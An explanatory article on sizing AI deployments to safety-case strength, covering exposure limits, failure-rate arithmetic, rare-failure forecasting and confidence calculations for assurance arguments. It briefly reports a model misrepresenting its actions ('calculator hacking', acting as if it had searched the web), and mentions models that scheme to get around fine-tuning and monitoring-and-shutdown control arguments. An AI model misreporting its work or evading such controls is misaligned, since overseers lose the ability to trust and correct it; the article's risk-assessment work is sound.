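# Matching the size of an AI deployment to the strength of its safety case

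## What does it mean to size a deployment to its safety case?

Sizing a deployment to its safety case means setting how widely a developer releases a system, and how much the system may do, according to how strong the safety case is. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and railway industries followed after disasters of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and reports critics' complaints that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that careless ones turn into paperwork. In the last few years, researchers, governments and AI companies have begun to apply safety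 cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a system that answers questions and also takes actions such as running code, sending messages and issuing refunds. Its safety team has written a good argument that the agent is safe, but the argument has gaps. The testers covered most, but not all, of the uses they could think of, and they tried one of the safeguards against only a handful of attackers. The company can now release the agent to 1,000 users, to a million, or to nobody. Even if it releases the agent to nobody, some risk remains, because its own engineers may keep using it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) says that even internal use as a coding assistant could call for testing first, for instance of whether the model can insert subtle vulnerabilities into code.

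### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the standard the system has to meet, and the top-level claim is that the system meets it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument breaks the top-level claim into smaller claims that together imply it. In this example, they are that the system would give no real help to people mounting conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, then has to support the smallest claims. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

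Scope is the setting in which the model is used, and it matters most for sizing. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which anyone with a free online account can reach the model through an API (an interface to a model that stays on the developer's computers), while an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected violations to staff. The example also allows for a year of expected improvement in what people can get out of the model. Once improvement has used up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

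### Four dimensions of exposure

Exposure is how much a system can affect the world. It has four dimensions, which a developer can set more or less separately. Breadth is who has access, which might be fifty vetted testers or anyone with an email address. Volume is how much those people use the system, in queries or tasks per day. Permission is what the system may do. For example, an agent might draft a refund for a clerk to approve, or it might pay the money out itself. Duration is how long the deployment runs before someone has to decide on it again.

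*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) includes most of these dimensions in its list of ways to restrict a model that is already in use. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of outputs per hour, remove features, prohibit certain applications, or shut the model down. Shevlane and colleagues give a more detailed list of things to adjust before release. It includes some that are easy to overlook, such as how long a chain of actions the model can take, and whether it can see many users' conversations at once and so make plans across them.

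Changing one dimension of a deployment can also change another. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that, after a long safe period, raises the number of prompts each customer may send per hour. Users had been experimenting with software that strings model calls together into an agent, and these agents, which stalled a few minutes into each hour under the old cap, now work. Soon people are using them to destabilise a small country's government, and a network of agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company changed only the volume of use, not the classes of user or the features available, but in effect this gave the model a new permission.

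### Gates and sizing rules

Safety cases are ordinarily used as a gate: a decision-maker reads the case and decides whether it is good enough to approve a release whose terms are already set. Buhl and colleagues describe this use as informing "go/no go" decisions to build, deploy, buy or license a system. Under a sizing rule, the decision-maker instead decides how extensive a release the case supports, for example 1,000 users for a month, with the system unable to make payments.

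Shevlane and colleagues drew an early version of the second idea. In their diagram, the developer raises the model's exposure step by step as evidence of its safety accumulates, and some of that evidence comes from the small early deployment. They give no formula for how much exposure a given amount of evidence should allow.

In practice, gates and sizing rules get mixed. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page contains the part of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign the Code commit to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, which is a gate. Otherwise, they must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The Code's examples of safeguards include staged access, where a company starts with vetted users and expands gradually based on monitoring. So a company that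 fails the gate with a wide release can pass it with a narrow one. A series of such gates, each for a larger deployment, comes close to a sizing rule but lacks an advance statement of how the size of each stage depends on the strength of the safety case.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives a worked example of partial approval. The system handles customer tickets and can trigger refunds. Full deployment stays blocked because the developer has not yet shown that the system respects one absolute prohibition, but the reviewers allow a pilot on 5% of tickets for 30 days. The example points out that the 5% cap limits only scale. Separate controls outside the model stop refunds over the limit and leaks between customers' accounts. The test results put an upper bound of 0.060 on the chance that an over-limit refund goes through when somebody forces the attempt. Running on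 5% of tickets instead of all of them reduces the number of attempts but does not change that bound.

### Why a smaller deployment needs a weaker claim

The British defence standard that Habli and colleagues quote defines a safety case as justifying a system "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". They criticise recent work on frontier AI for departing from this by judging a model's capabilities apart from any particular deployment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other physical machines, is stricter and requires the top-level claim to name the model version, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions and who has authority over what. On this view, a safety case for 1,000 users does not cover a million. Buhl and colleagues accordingly want developers to state which changes, including wider access, would need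 an updated case.

A smaller deployment can be justified by a weaker safety case. In a hypothetical 30-day stage, each user gives the agent ten tasks a day, so 1,000 users produce 300,000 tasks and a million users produce 300 million. If the company is willing to accept three harmful failures on average over the stage, its safety case has to show a failure rate of no more than one in 100,000 tasks with 1,000 users, or one in 100 million with a million users. Ordinary testing might support the first claim, but it is hard to see what testing could support the second.

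This works only if the company has set a limit on total harm. Some safety objectives are rates. A common one for self-driving cars is that the car must be at least as safe as a human driver, and that standard is the same for a fleet of ten cars as for a fleet of ten thousand. Starting small doesn't make such a claim easier to justify, although fewer people are harmed if the claim is false.

The arithmetic also assumes that harm comes in many small pieces, roughly in proportion to use. If a model is dangerous enough, one malicious user could do all the damage alone, and cutting a million users to 1,000 would then reduce the risk by much less than a factor of 1,000. Shevlane and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developer intends) could pose extreme risk even in a restrictive, scaled-back deployment. The right size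 for such a model may be zero, so a sizing rule must allow for that result.

### The probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

The claim "The agent fails harmfully on at most one task in a million" includes a probability of failure. "We are 90% sure of that" adds a second probability, which is how confident we are that the claim is true. People easily confuse the two.

Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster expects sun all day tomorrow. In the past, there was no sun on one in 20 of the days when the forecaster predicted it. If that record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can say that tomorrow will probably be sunny and add, "I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% expresses confidence in the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast, so it would still make sense if the forecast were itself a probability,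 such as a 70% chance of rain.

How strongly anyone should believe that a deployed system will be safe depends on both numbers, and Barrett and colleagues describe a trade-off between them. A developer can claim with lower confidence that the system poses no cyber risk at all, or claim with higher confidence only that the chance of damage above some amount stays below some percentage. If the size of the release is fixed, making the weaker claim means tolerating more harm. A smaller release lets the developer make the weaker claim without tolerating more harm. The company with 1,000 users can claim one failure in 100,000 instead of one in 100 million and still expect no more than three failures.

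*Probing the Improbable*, a paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) on very unlikely catastrophes, shows how to put the two numbers together. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. A risk report gives only the probability of X if A holds, whereas the reader wants the probability of X:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times what the report stated. This correction hardly matters when the stated risk is already around 10%, but it accounts for nearly all of the total risk when the stated risk is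 tiny, as it has to be in the safety case for a very large deployment.

The same calculation applies to the agent, again with hypothetical numbers. The company is 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in a million tasks, and it guesses that if this claim is false, the rate could be one in a thousand. Over 300,000 tasks, that makes 0.3 failures if the claim is true and 300 if it is false. The weighted average is about 30, ten times the three failures the company was willing to accept, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. On these figures, the company could serve roughly 100 users and stay within its limit of three failures. The result depends heavily on the guess of one in a thousand, which a safety case need not include, since the developer has been arguing that the claim is true. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is usually the hardest to estimate.

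### What a sizing rule needs

The developer first needs a measure of exposure, in units that track the harm. These might be miles driven for a car and tasks completed for an agent. The developer also needs a separate record of the agent's permissions, because the number of tasks doesn't show whether the agent could move money.

Sizing a deployment to its safety case requires a number, or at least a grade, for confidence in that case. Barrett and colleagues expect the required confidence to rise with the stakes, so one fixed bar for every system would be a mistake. The EU Code, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, handles doubt with a safety margin rather than a number. Companies must add the margin in case their tests missed some of what the model can do or somebody gets around the safeguards.

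The third requirement is a risk budget, the amount of harm or chance of harm that the developer or a regulator accepts for a stage. *CENTRY* (2026) treats a budget as a maximum allowable risk and keeps a running estimate of how much of it each part of an AI system (data, hardware, model) uses. It warns that the total can stay within budget while one component exceeds its share, because unused budget elsewhere hides the excess. This applies to deployments too. For example, having fewer wrong refunds than it allowed for does not entitle a company to leak more private data.

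The last part is a rule for moving between stages, written before the first one starts. A simple version is the canary release in software, where a new version goes to a small share of users first. In the *R-BED* example, the pilot cannot widen until there is evidence on the unresolved prohibition and the person responsible for the risk has signed off. The rule must also allow the deployment to shrink, so the developer must be able to withdraw access. O'Brien and colleagues limit their toolkit to models behind an interface for this reason. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone can copy them, and the company no longer controls who uses the model, how much, for what or for how long.

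## How does risk grow as a deployment grows?

The simplest way to calculate how risk grows is to treat a deployment as a long run of separate occasions on which the system can succeed or fail. Reliability engineers call each occasion a demand. It might be a chat query, an agent's task or a mile driven. Let p be the failure rate, meaning the probability of a harmful failure on one demand, and let n be the number of demands. Assume that p never changes and that the demands are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. Then:

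Expected number of failures = np

Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The second formula starts from the chance that nothing goes wrong. The system gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, so it gets through all n with probability (1 − p)^n, and what remains is the chance of at least one failure. For a failure rate of one in a million, the results are:

| Demands | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
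|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

At 1,000 demands the two formulas give almost the same number, but the gap grows as n approaches 1/p, which here is a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day at a one-in-a-million failure rate. It treats the chance of a failure as roughly equal to the expected number of failures, which is one, but about 37% of days would have no failure and about 26% would have two or more.

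Which measure of risk matters depends on the harm. A company that can tolerate some wrong refunds cares about the expected number of failures, np, which halves when the deployment halves. If even one failure is unacceptable, the company cares about the chance of at least one, and a smaller deployment may hardly reduce it. When p is one in a million, going from 10 million demands to 5 million cuts the expected failures from ten to five, but the chance of at least one only falls from 99.995% to 99.3%. To make a failure unlikely, the company has to stay far below 1/p demands or lower p.

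### What counts as a failure

The np formula requires an estimate of p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimated it by giving models the same prompts repeatedly. It tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories of a safety benchmark. Each model first answered every prompt three times, as in an ordinary benchmark run, and then 100 times. With three repetitions, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 repetitions, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%, which by the np formula means 19,504 and 7,821 failures per 100,000 queries.

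Broadwater attributes the contrast to the depth of sampling, but that can't fully explain it, because asking more often makes an average less noisy without moving it up or down. Gemma's answers from the long run score about 0.88 on the benchmark's scale, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

The numbers also depend heavily on the definition of failure. The figures above include incoherent answers and answers that never clearly refuse a harmful request. When Broadwater counted only answers with harmful content, the rates fell to 5,361 and 1,262 per 100,000. All the prompts came from a safety benchmark, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, where most people ask for nothing dangerous.

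### Forecasting failures that testing missed

A single p averages the probability of a dangerous answer over very different queries. Most queries would never produce one, but a few might do so half the time, and a larger deployment is more likely to include some of those few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller test, in which nothing went wrong, to try to predict how likely the worst queries in a deployment are to produce a dangerous answer.

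They begin with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a question 999 times and answer it on the thousandth, so a query can look safe and still have an elicitation probability above zero. From these probabilities they define two measures for a deployment of n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
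- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each one once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query.

The aggregate risk of a deployment can be high even when its riskiest query is unlikely to cause a failure. If a hypothetical deployment handles 100,000 queries, each with a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

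The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to this relationship for the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. If the line has slope a and intercept b, one query in n exceeds a score of −(log n + b)/a.

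Here is how that works with hypothetical numbers. A developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest score, which about one query in 100 reaches, is −2.0, and the highest, which about one in 1,000 reaches, is −1.5. The score has risen by 0.5 for a tenfold increase in rarity, so the line continues at that pace:

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
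| 1,000 (tested) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

The worst query in the test had about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the developer should expect the worst query to have about a 19% chance.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They forecast from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the results with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of just the top ten.

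The paper's method had a mean absolute log error of 1.7, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal method. The logs are base 10, so its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, and the log-normal forecasts by about 250. The paper's method came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

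The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, because the main experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, and the average error in plain probability was under 0.02. A smaller experiment came closer to practice by sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the worst query's chance of a harmful answer passed 50% in deployment but not in the test, the forecasts gave warning in 75% of cases.

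### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They also assume that users don't adapt, whereas a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. Because the line depends on only ten scores, a different draw of test queries can shift the forecast considerably.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the risk for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

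They explain that a deployment can contain a rare kind of input that is entirely missing from the test set. Suppose a chat model refuses harmful requests except on one prompt in every hundred million. Testers who try a million prompts will probably never find such a prompt, but users who send ten billion will send about a hundred of them. The line doesn't describe these prompts if they behave differently from the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecaster can fix this from common inputs alone, and they propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst cases do fall on the line. Fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for a small language model instructed never to reveal a password, and by a factor of 14 for a simple agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps.

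The number of queries, n, doesn't fully measure a deployment's exposure. Ten thousand people who each send ten queries probably bring more kinds of input than a hundred people who each send a thousand, although the total is the same. A developer who tests with a narrow group and then opens the system to everyone changes the distribution of inputs as well as their volume.

Even rewording a question can change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions, with no attempt to trick the target model. For one question, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated five-in-a-trillion chance of answering harmfully, and a paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in a thousand.

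Repeated sampling alone is not enough to measure probabilities that small, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily, then sample from that version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives an answer with probability 10% and the original with probability 0.001%, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from repeated sampling of the original model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

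They also ran the brute-force sampling, drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Finally, they estimated risks on 30% of the paraphrased questions and used those estimates to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. This is an easy test, since the second group is only a little over twice the size of the first and a random split puts paraphrases of the same question in both. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on fairly small models that answer without a separate reasoning step.

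### Forecasts against real traffic

OpenAI has checked forecasts of model misbehaviour against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies and later compared those rates with the rates in real use. Over three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

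The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Expected failures equal the number of conversations times the failure rate, so an error in the rate changes the expected count by the same factor. In ten million conversations, the developer would expect 170 cases and get 3,520. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, though it did better where rates had changed substantially.

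So a developer can estimate p to within a factor of several for common failures, but rare failures are much harder to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rarer events in steps in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They sample prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations on them, and repeat. They then multiply the shares of prompts that pass each step to get the probability of the final event. They applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But they studied runaway and repetitive output on artificially generated prompts, and they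 warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. A developer can use such numbers to compare models, but not as the value of p in np.

### Harm that doesn't follow the number of users

The analysis so far counts failures, but harm also depends on how much damage each one does. A fuller formula is expected harm = nph, where h is the average harm per failure. Cutting the number of users lowers n, but in three situations n is the wrong factor to reduce, or reducing it helps less than it seems to.

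A small deployment can still be risky if a single action has wide effects. Suppose ten clerks use an agent that can delete records from a database of a million customers' accounts, and that it wrongly wipes the database once in a million tasks. If each clerk gives it 100 tasks a day, it does 365,000 tasks a year and has a 31% chance of wiping the database in that time. Taking away its permission to delete would remove this risk however many people used it. Harm can also happen before release. Williams and colleagues decided against letting an unreleased model act on live systems during testing because it could immediately leak information or do damage.

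A fault can also affect every copy of a system at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so that a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Failures are then not independent, which changes the risk even if the expected number of failures stays the same. Suppose a million users each have a one-in-a-million chance of a failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, there is about one a day, and more than five in a day is very rare. If they all share a cause, nearly every day passes without a failure, but on one day in a million the system fails for every user. The average is one failure a day in both cases. With a shared cause, cutting the number of users reduces how many are affected when the system fails, but doesn't make that failure less likely.

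Shared causes can raise p as well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing. A developer relies on independence twice if they multiply the failure rates of several safeguards to get a very small p and then use that p to justify a very large n.

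In the last situation, a single user causes all the harm. Suppose one user in 100,000 has the intent and skill to do this. The chance of including such a person is 1% among 1,000 random users, 63% among 100,000, and 99.995% among a million. Cutting a million users to 100,000 therefore leaves most of the risk. Attackers also seek out access, so they aren't a random sample. Checking who the users are may help more. The risk also grows with the number of attempts per user. If a forbidden question gets a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, someone with ten tries has a 1% chance of success, and someone with 5,000 has a 99.3% chance.

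### Which limit suits which harm

Each kind of harm therefore responds to a different dimension of exposure:

| Kind of harm | What makes it grow | Dimension to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Many small, separate failures, such as wrong refunds | The total number of tasks | Volume and duration |
| Failures that only unusual requests trigger | The variety of requests | Breadth |
| A fault that strikes all copies at once | The number of users at that moment sets the size; time in operation sets the chance | Breadth for the size, duration for the chance |
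| One action with wide effects | How far a single action reaches | Permission |
| One user who causes the whole harm | Whether that person has access, and how many attempts they get | Breadth, in the sense of who rather than how many, and volume per user |

Limiting a deployment's breadth reduces small, separate failures only to the extent that fewer users bring fewer tasks. If a company doubles its users and halves the number of tasks each may submit, it should expect the same number of wrong refunds as before, provided the new users make the same kinds of requests.

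Most deployments could cause several of these harms, and the company has to set a limit for each. A million tasks a month might be acceptable for the refund agent from the earlier example if it can only issue small refunds, but even ten clerks using it may be too many if it can also delete the customer database.

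## Can confidence in a safety argument be given as a number?

Testing can measure how often common failures occur, but for rare ones a developer has to rely partly on argument. The 10% doubt about the refund agent's safety case, which accounted for nearly all of its expected failures, was an invented figure. A real developer would need a basis for that figure, and researchers have been proposing ways to calculate it since the 1990s.

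Assurance 2.0 is the method researchers have tried on frontier AI. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialise in critical software, introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

### How Assurance 2.0 works

In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and estimate probabilities last (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). Each claim has to follow from the claims beneath it, and the evidence has to be good enough for the lowest claims to count as true. If a step holds only under certain conditions, the developer writes them down as a "sideclaim". For example, a developer might argue from test results that a program contains no unreachable code. The sideclaim is that the testers measured coverage of the compiled program, because measuring coverage of the source code wouldn't be enough.

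Next, the assessors look for defeaters, specific reasons why the argument might be wrong. A defeater can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or challenge the step from the evidence to the claim. Barrett and colleagues want people who did not write the case to do much of the searching, since those who wrote it would like it to succeed. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Until a defeater is resolved, the assessors treat the claim it challenges, and every claim above it, as unsupported.

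The assessors only then estimate how likely each of the lowest claims is to be true, given its evidence, and carry these estimates up to the top-level claim. A claim can be highly probable without strong evidence. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's illustrations, a program passes its tests 98.5% of the time if it is correct and 33% of the time if it isn't. A pass leaves the assessor 99.5% confident that the program is correct, but on the same assumptions the assessor was already 98.5% confident before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to check how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In this example, a pass is only about three times as likely if the program is correct as if it isn't.

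### Two rules for combining confidence

Suppose a claim is true only if several smaller claims are all true. Write c for the confidence in each smaller claim and d for the doubt, so that d = 1 − c. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules:

Product rule: confidence in the main claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Sum of doubts: doubt about the main claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The product rule assumes that the smaller claims are independent. The sum of doubts does not. The main claim fails if at least one smaller claim is false, and the chance of that can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. If two claims are sometimes false together, the sum counts those cases twice, which only makes the estimate of doubt too high. With two claims at 90% each, the possibilities are:

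| How the two claims go wrong | Chance that both are true |
|---|---|
| Always together | 90% |
| Independently | 81% |
| Never together | 80% |

The product rule gives 81%, which is right only in the middle case. The sum of doubts gives a lower bound of 80%, which is right in all three. Bloomfield and Rushby identify this bound as the Fréchet bound, a standard result in probability that holds however the claims are related. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that it assumes independence, like the product rule.

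### A cyber-misuse argument with seven parts

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They expanded one part of an existing template with invented details. This part deals with new kinds of attack, which a developer can't test for because nobody knows what they are. The argument in this part is that past attacks of new kinds did not cause more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of detection, and that the company could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

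The calculation covers only the seven-day claim. It depends on three smaller claims:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

Each of these has one probability based on its evidence and another for a sideclaim about that evidence, for instance that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. A further sideclaim, that the three steps follow each other without delay, brings the total to seven numbers.

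For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three smaller claims given their evidence, and some doubt about the sideclaims. The product rule gives about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the other rule gives a lower bound of zero.

They then asked what it would take to reach 95%. If all seven parts get the same confidence, the sum of doubts allows each a doubt of 0.05 / 7, or about 0.7%. The product rule requires the confidence in each part to be the seventh root of 0.95. Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, the product would be only 70%.

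A complete safety case has many more than seven parts. If it had 100, an overall confidence of 95% would require about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues consider even 99.3% extremely difficult to reach, because some of the claims are predictions about people. One depends on whether executives would shut down a product that earns money.

The product rule is exactly right for this example because the claims form a sequence, and each already assumes that the one before it succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and found that the rule's assumption of independence does not cause the low result, even though the same teams and budget lie behind all three steps.

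### Estimates from a panel of language models

The calculation needs probabilities for the lowest claims, and Barrett and colleagues looked for a repeatable way to estimate them. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played 40 roles such as economist and futurist. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points.

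They first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's own forecasters. Good calibration means that events a forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because a forecaster who gives every question the same probability can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the panel did give less extreme answers than the site.

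The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template holds. It gave 71% to the worry that cyber risks may develop faster than monitoring, 67% to the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, and 73% to the worry that attackers may have datasets the evaluators lack. The only estimate below 60% was 19%, for the possibility that a model schemes and gets around fine-tuning. If the eight estimates were right and independent, the chance that none of the defeaters holds would be about three in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues expect that more work on the case would resolve most of the defeaters.

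Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of four to seven points. But copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be. The seven-part calculation also didn't use these estimates; all of its figures were assumed.

### How separate arguments can help

Under both original rules, every additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case can get a worse score than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They now choose the calculation according to how the smaller claims support the main one. In their example, an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three smaller claims:

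| How the smaller claims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and may be related in any way | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| All must be true, and each depends on the ones before | Product of conditional probabilities (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 85% |
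| Each supports the whole claim, but they overlap completely | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

The same three estimates lead to a doubt of anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, depending on how the assessor judges the claims to be related. That judgement can therefore matter far more than small errors in the estimates.

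The last row is the most attractive to a developer. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and automatic code analysis gives 90% confidence in the same claim. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both fail is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by the confidence that the methods are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%. This can't be quite right, because the developer would still have 95% confidence from testing alone even if the code analysis added nothing. Averaging the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 99%.

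Separate safety arguments often share an assumption, which limits the gain from combining them. For example, two arguments might both assume that an AI model behaves in use as it does in tests. If each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and two percentage points of that come from the shared assumption, the chance that both are wrong is about 2.1%. It would be 0.25% if the arguments were independent. A third argument with the same assumption would barely help, since the chance that all three are wrong can't fall below 2%. To reduce it further, the developer has to test the assumption itself or find an argument that doesn't need it.

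### The case against the numbers

The most thorough criticism is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016, journal version 2017), by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway. They examined twelve techniques, trying to reproduce each technique's worked example and then changing the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine. The other three had no worked example they could use.

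One technique scores how well the evidence supports a safety claim. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards, then replaced the good evidence about one of them with very poor evidence. The score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other hazards outweighed the bad result. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

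With another technique, they entered 0.1% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, and the technique still gave 86% confidence that the system was safe.

Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that any of the techniques work. The evidence for one was an experiment with 31 master's students, and for another it was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. None of the techniques came with a trustworthy source for the input probabilities. Graydon and Holloway worry that people will trust precise-looking results more than they should.

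Many practitioners share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can mislead. Before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too optimistic. Words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure.

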